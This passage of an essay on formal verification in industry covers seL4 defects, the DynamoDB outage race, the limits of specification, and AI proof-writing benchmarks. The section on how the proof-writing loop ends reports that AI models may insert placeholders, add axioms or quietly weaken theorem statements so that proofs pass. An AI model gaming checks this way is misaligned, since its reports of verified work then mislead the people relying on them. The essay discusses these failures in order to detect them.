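| 16, July 2026 | Crash during cache maintenance (32-bit Arm) | Yes | Cache assumption |
| 16 | Escape from a virtual machine into the kernel (64-bit x86) | No | Unproved code |
| 16 | A register leaking between threads (Arm with virtualisation) | Yes | Context-switching assumption |

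The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) starts with ordinary changes, whereas the other three sets of release notes start with security fixes.

The crash on 32-bit Arm is the most instructive entry. A cache holds copies of recently used memory, and a program may ask the kernel to make the copies match the original, which is called cache maintenance. Suppose a program maps a page of memory, making it available at some address, and then removes the table that contains the mapping. The program's capability for the page still records the old address, although nothing is mapped there any more. If the program then asks for cache maintenance on the page, the kernel uses the old address without checking it, the processor reports a fault, and the whole system stops.

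The proof could not catch this defect because it treats cache operations as having no effect on the kernel's behavior. In its list, the Foundation adds that this is true "if they are used correctly", but here the kernel was using them incorrectly. The defect was in every earlier version, on the family of processors for which the team had first proved the kernel. In 2024 the developers fixed a related crash on 64-bit Arm and correctly noted that 32-bit configurations did not have that problem. Nobody reported this defect for another two years. The damage was probably limited, because systems built with seL4's two standard frameworks do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger the defect.

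The leaking register is a milder case of the same problem. When the kernel switches between threads, it must save and restore the processor's registers, and the proofs assume that it does this correctly. It failed to do so for one register, PAR_EL1. With the right timing, code running at the privilege level of a virtual machine's operating system could overwrite the value that similar code in another thread was about to read. On 64-bit Arm, the fault had been present since version 9.

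The escape from a virtual machine was worse than either. A hostile virtual machine, together with the program that manages it, could make the kernel jump to an address the attacker chose and so run any code with full privileges. Release 13 of seL4 introduced the defect when it added 64-bit virtual machines on x86. People verify kernels to avoid this sort of defect, but nobody had verified this configuration. Users who choose seL4 for its proofs but need that feature do not get the proved guarantees.

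None of these notes reports an error in the specification. The closest case is the reverting timer settings. A program that manages a virtual machine could change the machine's timer, and under some circumstances the kernel would later restore the old values. Alison Felizzi and Ryan Barry found this independently while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. That proof works mostly with the abstract specification and comes after the proof of functional correctness, for which release 13 already had a configuration. The specification may therefore have described the wrong behavior, and the code may have matched it. But the fault may equally have been in register handling that the proofs assume to be correct, and the notes don't show which. They also have no category for specification errors, and the developers could list a correction to the specification as an ordinary interface change.

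Extending the proofs has also turned up errors. According to the notes for release 16, Proofcraft's work on the mixed-criticality version, which people had been using for years without a proof, uncovered several of the problems fixed in that release.

### Auditing the parts without proofs

Release 17 came out later in 2026. Its developers concentrated on unverified configurations and on code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. In the announcement, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, for reporting several of the issues. The announcement doesn't list the defects individually, so it doesn't show which of them affected verified configurations. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic found the ones it reported, though the company very likely used its models.

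The Foundation says the improvements were in the parts of the kernel about which the proofs "do not make guarantees". If so, an outside audit of a kernel that many people would like to break found nothing wrong with the proved code. But this is the Foundation's own summary, and the audit was directed at the unproved parts, so it was unlikely to find errors elsewhere.

In the spring of 2026, a programmer used Claude to help heavily test lean-zip, a program that compresses and extracts files. It is written in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Its proofs cover compression and decompression, including the theorem that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. According to the account quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. That result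 excludes the Lean runtime, the support code that every Lean program needs.

The tests did find two bugs. One was in the module that reads the headers of a ZIP archive, which had no theorems. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and the module reserved that much memory without checking that the figure was plausible, so a tiny file whose header gave an enormous size could exhaust the machine's memory. The other bug, in the Lean runtime, was a heap buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. This bug is more serious because it can affect other Lean programs, however good their proofs are. The blog kirancodes.me compares the missing proofs for the archive reader with CompCert's unproved front end. The comparison is fair, because anyone told that "lean-zip is proved correct" would probably assume that the proof covered opening a ZIP file.

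### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer find the database DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that translates internet names into network addresses.

One component, the Planner, regularly produces a plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the failure of one does no harm. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to one address at a time and, when finished, deletes plans much older than the one it applied.

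That night one Enactor was unusually slow. With invented plan numbers, the events at DynamoDB's main address went like this:

| Step | Plan in force |
|---|---|
| Enactor A checks that its plan, number 10, is newer than the current one | 9 |
| Enactor B makes the same check for plan 50 | 9 |
| B applies plan 50 | 50 |
| A, after its long delay, applies plan 10 | 10 |
| B deletes all plans much older than 50, including plan 10 | none |

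The address no longer resolved to anything. Because the plan was missing, the Enactors also could not apply a new one, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

This is the same mistake as in the counter example, where two processes read a number before either writes it back. A's check was correct when made but out of date by the time A acted on it. The five steps can come in ten orders if each Enactor does its own steps in sequence. In three orders, A checks after B has applied plan 50, so the check fails and A stops. In another three, A applies its plan first and B's plan replaces it. In the remaining four, A's check succeeds but A writes after B. Two of those reproduce the outage, because A writes just before the deletion. In the other two, A tries to apply a plan that B has already deleted, a case AWS's account does not cover.

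A model checker can go through the ten possible orders of the steps instantly. Soon after AWS published its account, outsiders built models of the race. Waqas Younas wrote one for the model checker Spin, and Murat Demirbas based a TLA+ version on it. Both reproduce the failure. The models are only weak evidence that AWS would have avoided the outage by using its own methods, because Younas and Demirbas already knew from AWS's account which components mattered, that the check and the write were separate steps, and that the deletion was part of the problem. Someone modelling the Enactor beforehand might have treated the check and the write as one step. Only three orders would then remain, all harmless, and the model checker would have reported no error. Leaving out the deletion would also have hidden the empty address, although the model would still have broken a rule that an old plan must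 never replace a newer one.

Nobody outside AWS seems to know whether its engineers had specified this component. Brooker's slides from 2024 named DynamoDB as a user of TLA+, but the specification described in 2014 covered replication and group membership, which are only parts of the service. AWS's account of the outage doesn't mention formal specification, either in explaining the failure or among the planned repairs. The error therefore can't be classified with any confidence. If AWS had no model of the Enactor, this was not a failure of formal methods. If it had one, the model was wrong about a step or lacked a property. An engineer trained in TLA+ would quite likely have modelled the check and the write as separate steps, because much of the training is in looking for such gaps. It is harder to realise in advance that the software that updates the directory deserves the same attention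 as the database.

The race directly caused less than three hours of the disruption. DynamoDB was back by 2:40 a.m., but AWS did not declare the event over until 2:20 p.m. One reason was EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. The system that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each server, which it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage the leases ran out. Afterwards the system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that the attempts timed out and more were queued. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles the self-sustaining overload that Brooker and others had warned about. The engineers had no established procedure for it, but they solved the problem by 5:28 a.m. by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

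Even then, new virtual machines started faster than the network could be updated to include them. Health checks on the load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, began to fail even though the machines were working, and automation took those machines out of service. The automation relied on the assumption that a machine that fails its check is broken, which held under normal conditions.

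### A shorter list of doubts

People who searched for errors in CompCert, the three distributed systems, lean-zip and seL4 reported no clear case of proved code breaking its own specification, but they found many errors outside that code. The proofs help anyone deciding whether to trust a system by narrowing the search for errors. Before the proof, an error could be anywhere in seL4's C code. Now the places to look first are a few hundred lines of assembly, the boot code, the handling of caches and registers, and the specification. The list is shorter for a system that needs none of the unverified options, and longer for a design checked in TLA+, because it then includes the code itself.

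Somebody still has to check each assumption on the list. The kernel was violating the cache assumption even though it was public, precise and only a few lines long.

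## What made these domains possible to specify

Each of the three organisations specified only part of what it built. Matra wrote about a third of the Line 14 software in B, the seL4 proof covers a kernel without a file system or network code, and AWS engineers usually modelled one algorithm inside a much larger service. Calling railways, operating systems or cloud services specifiable domains would therefore be misleading, because the engineers specified a core of each and either did not attempt the rest or gave up on it. The difference between that core and the rest is the best clue to what a formal specification needs.

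### What the engineers left out

As Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (2009), the safety-critical part of the Line 14 software controls how trains run and stop and when train and platform doors open. Matra chose to specify this part because mistakes in it could kill people. Nobody reports having tried and failed to specify the other two thirds of the software. It may have been just as easy to specify, but not worth the money.

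Heiser describes the seL4 designers' rule that the kernel should provide mechanisms without policy. For example, the designer of each system, not the kernel, sets how much memory each program gets. A car and a shop till need different policies, so a specification that fixed one of them would be wrong for the other. By leaving policy out, the kernel's designers avoided questions that have no single right answer.

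seL4's designers made an exception for the boot code, which decides what resources the kernel uses and which capabilities exist at the start. It is one of the few parts of the kernel without a proof. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality writes that the x86 boot code is written for a processor in an older mode, although the firmware of modern servers has already switched the processor to 64-bit mode. Schwyn proposes moving such decisions into a separate program that runs first and gives the kernel a map of its resources. That would also make the kernel's starting state easier to specify.

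Newcombe and colleagues at AWS could use TLA+ to look for lost data because a committed record is either present and correct or it isn't. Overload was harder to specify because slowness is a matter of degree. A pause of a tenth of a second is normal and a pause of an hour is an outage, but in 2014 the engineers had no workable way to define where failure begins. Probabilistic models of overload came later, which suggests that what engineers can specify depends partly on the models available to them.

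Other engineers have chosen a core in the same way. Woodcock and colleagues describe how the firm Praxis rebuilt part of Tokeneer, a secure entry system, for the US National Security Agency. Praxis wrote the core in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof, and used ordinary Ada for the software connecting it to simulated devices. Requirements, specification and design took 96 of the project's 260 person-days, compared with 75 for coding and proving the core.

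### Seven features

The cases suggest seven features that might make a task possible to specify. The table compares these features with the core that the engineers chose in each case, and lists some of what they left out.

| Feature | Line 14 | seL4 | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete states behind a narrow interface | Mostly: occupied blocks, doors and brakes, though speeds and distances are harder | Yes: a fixed set of system calls | Yes, in the model: machines, messages and records |
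| A failure that engineers can state exactly | Yes: a train moves with its doors open | Yes: the kernel takes a step that its specification forbids | Yes for lost data, no for overload |
| An environment whose relevant behavior they can list | Mostly: known track and trains, with a special processor to catch hardware faults | Partly: any user program, but only well-behaved devices | Yes for crashes and lost messages, no for response times |
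| Somebody with authority to settle the requirements | Yes: RATP | Yes: the kernel's designers | Yes: the team responsible for the service |
| A specification much shorter than the work | No | Only by about half | Yes |
| Freedom to redesign the product so that it can be checked | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed: engineers simplified the model instead |
| Requirements stable or reusable enough to repay the effort | Yes | Yes | No: services change constantly, but specifications are cheap |

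All three cases have discrete states, an exact statement of what counts as failure, a known environment and somebody in authority, though with gaps. Every other feature is missing from at least one case.

Engineers can specify the environment's behavior by describing the individual events that can occur, without having to foresee their combinations. Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers normally design for the "happy case", where nothing goes wrong, and then ask what might go wrong. The engineers stop long before they have imagined every rare combination. With TLA+, they state what has to go right, describe each possible event once, and let the model checker combine the events. If ten kinds of event were possible at every step, there would be 10³⁵ different sequences of 35 steps, but the engineer would have to describe only the ten kinds.

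Device drivers can be specified, but it is difficult because only the manufacturer knows for certain how the device behaves. Many driver bugs arise because the driver breaks the device's rules, and Liam Murphy of the University of New South Wales notes in the seL4 Summit abstracts that the datasheets describing those rules are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy's group therefore derives the rules from the circuit design of its own open-source chip. Galois, a company, verified an existing Ethernet driver against a model of the device that its engineers had reconstructed from an Intel datasheet.

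The same thing happened with timing. The seL4 group had worked out a guaranteed upper limit on how long the kernel takes to respond on an older Arm processor. According to Heiser, the analysis became outdated because Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes. The group has recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors. Timing is the most obvious gap in all three cases: B did not cover real-time behavior on Line 14, the seL4 confidentiality proof leaves out timing leaks, and AWS could not promise a deadline.

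The need for somebody in authority is easy to underestimate. A formal notation forces people to choose between different readings of a requirement, but it doesn't tell them which one is right. Lecture slides from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem give the example "all lights in the room are controlled by a switch". This could mean

there is one switch s such that, for every light l, s controls l

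or

for every light l, there is exactly one switch s such that s controls l.

A room with two lights, each with its own switch, fits the second formula but not the first. A logician can write either formula, but somebody has to ask the room's owner which one they mean.

In *Faultless Systems*, Abrial recommends writing a document, before any development begins, that defines how people will judge whether the system is correct. The people with authority must also be able to read the formal specification. Woodcock and colleagues report that the signalling engineers on SACEM did not know B, so the project team translated the specification back into French by hand.

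### What engineers can do without

Line 14 had more lines of B than of Ada, though the comparison is a little unfair because the B total includes the detailed refinements. At Roissy, where a tool wrote most of the refinements, people wrote about 66,000 lines of B for a program of 158,000 lines of Ada. Even that is too much for anyone to take in at a sitting, although one might expect a specification to be useful only if it is much shorter than the program, because people have to read it to judge whether it is right. Parnas (1998), in *"Formal methods" technology transfer will fail*, made a similar demand, that formal documents be easier to read than the programs they describe.

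The Japanese company FeliCa Networks wrote a 677-page specification in VDM++, another formal language, to develop the firmware for a payment chip in mobile phones. The specification had about 100,000 lines, some 60,000 of them test cases, and the firmware had about 110,000. The engineers found 278 defects in the requirements and specifications by reviewing the specification and running it like a program, without proving anything about it. A long specification can therefore still be worth writing, but the statement of what people care about most needs to be short, such as the rule that a train with open doors must stand still. They can then check the long specification against the short rule, as the seL4 team did for the integrity property.

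Changing a system's design can make it easier to specify, but the change may be too expensive. In the 1990s the software house Platform Seven developed Mondex, a smart card that holds electronic cash, and the contractor Logica had to prove that nobody could create money with it. Logica easily formalised the existing design, but struggled to find a simple description of the security rules that the design provably obeyed. According to Woodcock and colleagues, a very small design change would have made this much easier, but other engineers were already building the product and the change seemed too expensive. Logica still completed the proof, which filled 200 handwritten pages, and found a small security flaw while doing so.

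Stable requirements matter for similar reasons. Heiser writes that only a highly reusable product could justify the 11 person-years of proof that went into seL4. An AWS engineer who spends two weeks on a specification recovers the effort if it reveals one serious bug before launch, even if the design changes a year later. Engineers can also reuse proof techniques on similar work. When Rockwell Collins first proved the microcode of a processor correct, on the AAMP5, each instruction took more than 300 hours. Microcode is the low-level program inside a chip that carries out its instructions. On the next processor, the effort per instruction fell by almost a factor of ten for the 54 instructions, out of 80, that the engineers proved. The old techniques then stopped working on more complex instructions.

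The need for these three features therefore depends on how much checking people want. The teams behind Line 14 and seL4 wanted proofs about the code itself, so they needed a product designed for proof and a long period of use to justify the effort. AWS checked only designs, which it could do even for services that change every month.

### Money, tools and experts

A sceptic could attribute the three successes to money, effort and willing staff rather than to the domains. RATP paid several million euros to turn a prototype into a usable tool. The seL4 team spent nine person-years on tools and proof libraries. AWS had engineers willing to learn an unfamiliar language in their spare time, and managers who set aside working time for it in their annual plans.

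Suitable notation and tools clearly matter. Before its success with the AAMP5, Rockwell Collins tried to specify a small real-time executive, a program that resembles the core of an operating system, in a language called RAISE. The project failed. The engineers found the language too complex, and the tools checked only grammar and types and offered no help with proofs. The task was probably not the problem, since the seL4 team later verified a whole kernel. Railway interlocking has discrete states, some of them obviously forbidden, but RATP gave up on using B for it because the notation was too far from what signalling engineers knew and no supplier used B.

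Teams can acquire expertise, however. None of the 50 to 60 people on the FeliCa project knew the formal method when they started. They received training in Japanese and had an outside consultant throughout the project, which lasted more than three years. A customer who insists on formal methods, as RATP did, is harder to replace. The organisers of a 2026 seL4 Summit panel describe a deadlock: authorities won't require formal verification until the tools and services mature, companies won't invest in those without a market, and the market won't grow unless authorities require verification. June Andronick of Proofcraft has made some progress in Europe, where the drafters of an operating system standard under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have accepted three of Andronick's proposals to include formal verification. Before that, makers of a proved system would also have had to produce weaker evidence,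 such as the results of a tool that scans the code for memory errors.

Money and expertise do not always make a problem possible to specify. Amazon had plenty of both in 2014, and a strong commercial reason to prevent overload, but its engineers did not know how to specify it. The seL4 team includes leading proof engineers, but its proofs still leave out timing. Both teams specified other properties with the same people, tools and budget, so the obstacle must lie in the problem or in the available models of it.

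### Parnas's objection

David Parnas criticized formal methods as an insider, having worked on the analysis of the shut-down software for the Darlington nuclear power plant. In *Really Rethinking 'Formal Methods'*, Parnas (2010) asked why industry had not widely adopted the well-known methods and argued that researchers should question the assumptions behind them. In *The use of mathematics in software development*, Parnas (2011) wrote more bluntly that the promised improvement in the quality and cost of software "has never materialized".

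The Hebrew University slides summarise the 2010 argument that industry doesn't use formal methods, though it would use anything that brought benefits. If industry really used them, the argument goes, nobody would write papers about success stories. Those successes took heroic efforts, and many of them happened because clever people had studied the code closely.

Published success stories suggest that formal methods are still unusual in industry as a whole, since companies don't publish papers to announce that they have used a compiler. Railways are an exception. Suppliers have used B on many lines since 1998, and it has become fairly ordinary there. The claim that industry would adopt anything beneficial is weaker, because it assumes that companies can tell what is beneficial. In most of the projects that Woodcock and colleagues surveyed, the people involved reported no effect on time or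 cost, or had no data.

The point about clever people is the most serious, because it would explain the bugs found at AWS and in seL4 equally well. Rockwell Collins ran something close to a test of it. On the AAMP5, engineers found two errors in the microcode just by writing the specification, which fits Parnas's explanation. But the company also planted two very subtle errors in the microcode before giving it to the research institute SRI. SRI found both by working through the proofs, and Woodcock and colleagues write that it could have missed them only by failing to carry the proofs out. Two errors are a tiny sample, and the people at SRI were clever too, but the result suggests that proof can find errors by a routine that doesn't depend on anyone having a good idea.

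Parnas also listed 17 technical matters that researchers should rethink. One was that methods often ignore the finite limits of real computers, which are among the most common causes of bugs. Others concerned time and programs designed to run forever. In AdaCore's *Did SPARK 2014 Rethink Formal Methods?* (2016), Yannick Moy, who works on SPARK, discusses 13 of the 17 and claims a suitable answer to each. SPARK's tools prove, for instance, that a number never exceeds the largest value the computer can store. Moy's answer on time is only partial. Engineers can add variables that record the past and then prove a statement such as "for the past 50 activations, this input was zero", but Moy concedes that it is not easy to determine from source code how long a program takes to run.

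Moy's reply is useful on the technical points, though it comes from a company that sells the tool. It barely addresses adoption. Better notation may be necessary for wider use, but SPARK's improvements don't show that it is enough.

### The missing failures

The features listed here come from three successes, but a feature helps predict success only if it is less common among failures. Suppose nine in ten successful projects had a narrow interface. If only three in ten failed projects had one, finding a narrow interface in a new project would triple its odds of success. If nine in ten failed projects had one too, finding it would not change the odds. The three cases don't show how common these features are among failures, and companies rarely publish accounts of specifications they abandoned.

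Surveys do not solve the problem. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects in 2007 and 2008, in 56 cases directly from people who had worked on them. The participants reported better quality in 92% of the projects, and 95% agreed that the use of formal methods had been successful. For time and cost, the picture is less clear:

| Effect of formal methods | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
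|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |

The researchers sent an open invitation to as many communities as they could. They acknowledge that the sample may still lean towards the communities they had the strongest contacts with, and that dissatisfied people were probably less likely to answer. None of the respondents disagreed that their project had been a success, and none ruled out using a similar method again. This lack of dissent reflects who answered more than how well formal methods work, especially as the same paper describes the RAISE failure at Rockwell Collins. The survey does show that people have used these methods in many fields, including transport, finance, defence and telecommunications.

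Experts are less positive about industry in general. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 specialists and received answers from 130. Only 3% called the impact on industrial software development a success, while 64% called it a partial success and 29% a partial failure. Asked to choose from a list of obstacles, 72% selected engineers' lack of training and 67% the limitations of academic tools. Only 37% selected the statement that formal methods address just a small part of the relevant problems. A *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which covered 31 people in US aerospace, found similar barriers, mainly education, tools, and matters such as contracts and schedules.

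These answers suggest that the project matters more than the domain, but they come from specialists in formal methods, who have some reason to blame other people's training rather than the limits of their own methods. They have also mostly seen problems that somebody thought worth trying to specify, so they may overlook the ones that nobody could begin to specify.

More recent accounts do not change this picture much. *Formal Methods: From Academia to Industrial Practice* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020) reports many individual successes but no real change in how industry develops software. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) describes successes well beyond railways and other safety-critical fields, but it is another collection of successes. In slides for the British Computer Society, Bowen (2025) still finds formal methods little used in practice, except for safety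 and security. Successes can also go unpublished, as some of the experts told Garavel and colleagues that secretive companies use formal methods without advertising it.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the chip maker Inmos. In 1986 its engineers began designing the arithmetic unit of a new processor in the usual way. When they saw that this would require months of testing, a second effort began alongside the first, using a formal specification of the international standard for computer arithmetic. The formal development finished at least three months sooner, and Inmos put the cost of each month's delay at a million dollars. Users later found two bugs in this part of the chip's microcode, both introduced after the proved steps, one by a translation program and the other by an engineer's manual optimisation. This is a single comparison, reported by someone who worked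 on the formal side, and the task suited formal specification unusually well because a standards body had already settled most of the requirements.

For Line 14, seL4 and AWS, nobody knows what an equally careful team would have achieved without formal methods. Hoare pointed out in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that ordinary software had become dependable through strict reviews, well-chosen tests and the steady removal of errors from products in use. Twenty-five years of safe operation is therefore only weak evidence that a train system's specification made it safe.

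The lack of failed projects weakens some parts of the list more than others. Nobody can check work against a failure that nobody can state, or model an event without knowing that it exists, so the case for those features does not depend on counting projects. Hardware offers some further support, since chips have discrete states and a published instruction set, and several of Garavel's experts saw virtually no gap between research and industrial practice in that field.

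The features that affect cost require different evidence, because only a count of projects can show how often formal specification pays for itself. Some companies may well have had stable requirements, redesigned their product for proof and still lost money, and they had little reason to write a paper about it.

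## AI systems that write proofs and specifications

The two refinement proofs for seL4 took 11 person-years, five times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Since late 2025, AI systems have been able to do much of this kind of work. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for the programming language F*, describes the earlier record of AI in formal proof as "lots of promise but few real successes". It attributes the change to models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and especially to the coding agents built around them. These agents let a model read and edit files, run tools and keep working on a long task without a person directing each step.

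### How the proof-writing loop ends

Someone who wants an AI system to prove a theorem first needs the theorem and its definitions in the language of a proof assistant. The model proposes a proof, and the proof assistant either accepts it or returns an error message, for example that the proof cites a lemma that doesn't exist or leaves two cases unproved. The model uses the message to revise the proof and submits it again, repeating this until the proof assistant accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

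*IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a system that proves lemmas about a consensus protocol, a set of rules by which machines agree on a result. The system rarely proved a complex lemma on the first attempt. But it could also use error messages, a searchable database, a counterexample finder and Isabelle's automatic prover, and with all of these, the best openly available model reached a success rate of 94.4%.

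A file that the proof assistant accepts may not prove the theorem. The model may have written "sorry" in place of a difficult step, as seL4's developers did while they worked. It may have added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant takes as true without proof. A model asked to prove that a program never divides by zero could declare this as an axiom, which would reduce the proof to one line. Or the model may have changed the theorem. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by one of the developers of the CertiRocq compiler, warns that models can silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

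A short script can check a model's proof by searching for placeholders, listing the axioms the proof depends on, and copying the proof into a fresh file that contains the original theorem. The task is finished when the proof assistant accepts this file and the script finds no placeholders or new axioms. The whole test exists before the model starts, so completion is fully checkable. On Line 14, by contrast, the engineers who did the proofs also wrote the B model that determined what they had to prove.

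Some people rely on instructions instead. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a guidelines file that told the model never to change a definition or theorem statement unless explicitly instructed to. Instructions are weaker than a script because a model can disregard them.

### Three scores on seL4 theorems

The seL4 proofs are public, large and full of specialized terms, so researchers have used them to test AI systems. The three best-known results are success rates of 27%, 52% and 78%.

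*Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 340 lemmas, excluding any whose human proof was longer than 20 lines. GPT-4 had five tries at each lemma and proved 92 of them (27.06%). People had proved 72 of those 92 in a single line. GPT-4 proved one of the 59 lemmas whose human proofs were 7 to 20 lines long and written in seL4's usual style.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model, AutoReal-Prover, on existing seL4 proofs and explanations of their steps. They chose one theory file from each of seL4's ten categories of proof and tested the model on all 660 theorems in these files. It proved 341 (51.67%) with up to 256 tries per theorem, and 37.12% with five. For each theorem, the model received the lemmas and definitions that the human proof had used. Nobody has such a list for a new theorem, and finding the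 right lemmas is a large part of proving it. On a subset of 105 theorems, the model proved 57 with the list and 24 when it was trained and tested without one.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, combined a small trained model with a search. The model suggests 128 possible next steps, Isabelle tries them, and the search continues from the most promising results. Other tools discard any state of the proof that has a counterexample. If the search fails, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the job. The system proved 77.6% of the theorems. (The paper's own counts, 2,167 proved and 692 unsolved, give 75.8%.)

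| | Selene | AutoReal | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 340, none with a human proof over 20 lines | 660, all those in ten chosen files | About 2,900, from three sets kept out of training |
| Model | GPT-4 | Small model trained on seL4 proofs | Small model trained on seL4 proofs |
| Help | Five sample proofs | The lemmas and definitions in the human proof | Step-by-step search and Sledgehammer |
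| Tries | 5 complete proofs | 256 complete proofs | A search over single steps |
| Score | 27.06% | 51.67% | 77.6% |

These scores don't show a trend, because the theorems, the help and the number of tries all changed along with the models. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own theorems, it proved only 5.6%, even with the newer GPT-4o. Sledgehammer, which uses no language model, proved 40.3% of the same theorems by itself. On this set, then, the new system improves on earlier language models by far more than the published scores suggest, but it improves less on Sledgehammer, which Isabelle's users already had. *PROMISE* (2026) uses yet another set, of 223 seL4 theorems, so its results aren't directly comparable either.

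In these percentages, a one-line lemma also counts as much as a theorem that took an expert a week. The system built by He and colleagues proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. All the theorems it proved together account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test. The researchers also estimate from a simulation that the system saves experts 79.8% of the effort. They gave the system the first part of a human proof, lengthened it until the system could finish, and counted the rest as saved. The estimate again weights all theorems equally, and it assumes that a person would have started the proof correctly, so the 36.2% is probably a better guide to the work saved.

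A failed search is hard to interpret because the theorem may be false. On one of the three sets, He and colleagues found a genuine counterexample at some point in the search for 23 of the 241 unsolved theorems. They suspect that the benchmark's makers lost an assumption when they extracted these theorems from the seL4 files.

None of these results shows what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do. He et al. asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove one seL4 theorem that had a short human proof. Both models cited lemmas that do not exist, and both still failed after several rounds of error messages. But they had reasoned for only about a minute, and a coding agent could have searched the seL4 files for the right lemmas. Tools made a large difference for the general-purpose model DeepSeek V3.2, which proved 5.5% of a sample of 200 theorems on its own and 52% with step-by-step search, retrieval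 of similar proofs and Sledgehammer. A current agent would very likely prove more than 52%.

### Thousands of lines in a few days

The best evidence about agents comes from people who have used them on their own projects. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 attempt to use Lean to formalise an old research paper about concurrent programs. The author directed the agent Claude Code like a project manager and wrote almost no Lean by hand. The agent got about halfway through the plan, with 2,535 lines of code, but the author thought doing the work by hand would have been much faster.

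Rare conceptual mistakes caused most of the delay. The agent would misunderstand something, write the misunderstanding into a comment and later rely on the comment. Lean reported no error because the definitions, though wrong, were consistent. More than 60% of the code was definitions, and the author writes that only a careful and very laborious audit would show whether they were all correct.

By February 2026, progress was much faster. The CertiRocq developer asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to prove that one of the compiler's transformations preserves the meaning of programs. The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, sometimes working unattended overnight. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer wrote no proof code, but chose which part to tackle next and explained the reasoning in plain language when the agent got stuck.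 The agent also had a model to follow, because the developer had already proved a related transformation correct and told it to use the same technique.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* lists other projects of this kind:

| Project | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One transformation in the CertiRocq compiler (Rocq) | 7,800 lines | About 96 hours |
| Type safety of act, a language for specifying smart contracts | 4,400 lines | A weekend |
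| Theory behind a safety check in the Move programming language (Lean) | 39,000 lines | Less than a month |
| About 50 textbook algorithms and data structures (F*) | Over 100,000 lines | Weeks |

The act project started from a handwritten proof of about 45 pages, in which the model found a small error. In the lean-zip project, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct. The program's archive reader turned out to have a bug.

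The proofs are solid evidence because anyone can recheck them by machine. The evidence about time is weaker because it comes from enthusiasts who timed their own successes, and people whose agents failed had less reason to write about it. Line counts can also mislead. For one seL4 theorem, He and colleagues' system produced 29 steps where the human proof was a single compound command. A longer proof is just as valid, but it may break more easily when the program changes. This may not matter much if an agent can repair or replace the proof overnight.

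### OpenAI's mathematics papers

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It included formalizations in Lean and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

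A much larger release on 6 October gives some idea of the failure rate. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 unsolved research problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a remarkable rate for so little prompting.

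The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with code that a computer can check. People have to read the other 400 or so. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean does not accept a proof with a mistaken step, so presumably the three papers had no checkable code, or the code proved something different from the text.

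Proving the wrong statement is less of a danger in mathematics than in software. Specialists know the exact statement of a famous conjecture and would soon notice if someone had proved an easier one instead. A new payroll program or file server has no ready-made statement, so someone has to write one, and researchers have begun to test whether models can.

### Testing models as authors of specifications

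Most benchmarks for verified code provide the specification and ask only for a program and a proof. The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues does this, so its scores don't measure whether a model can write a specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, also given the specifications, wrote a program and proved it correct for 62.1% of the problems in a translated version of another benchmark, CLEVER.

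In its original form, CLEVER also tests specifications. It has 161 small programming problems, each with a description in English and a formal specification that a person wrote. The model has to do four things:

1. Write its own formal specification from the English description, without seeing the human one.
2. Prove that the two specifications are equivalent.
3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program meets the human specification.

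When CLEVER's creators tested the models of 2025, the best got through all four steps on one problem out of 161.

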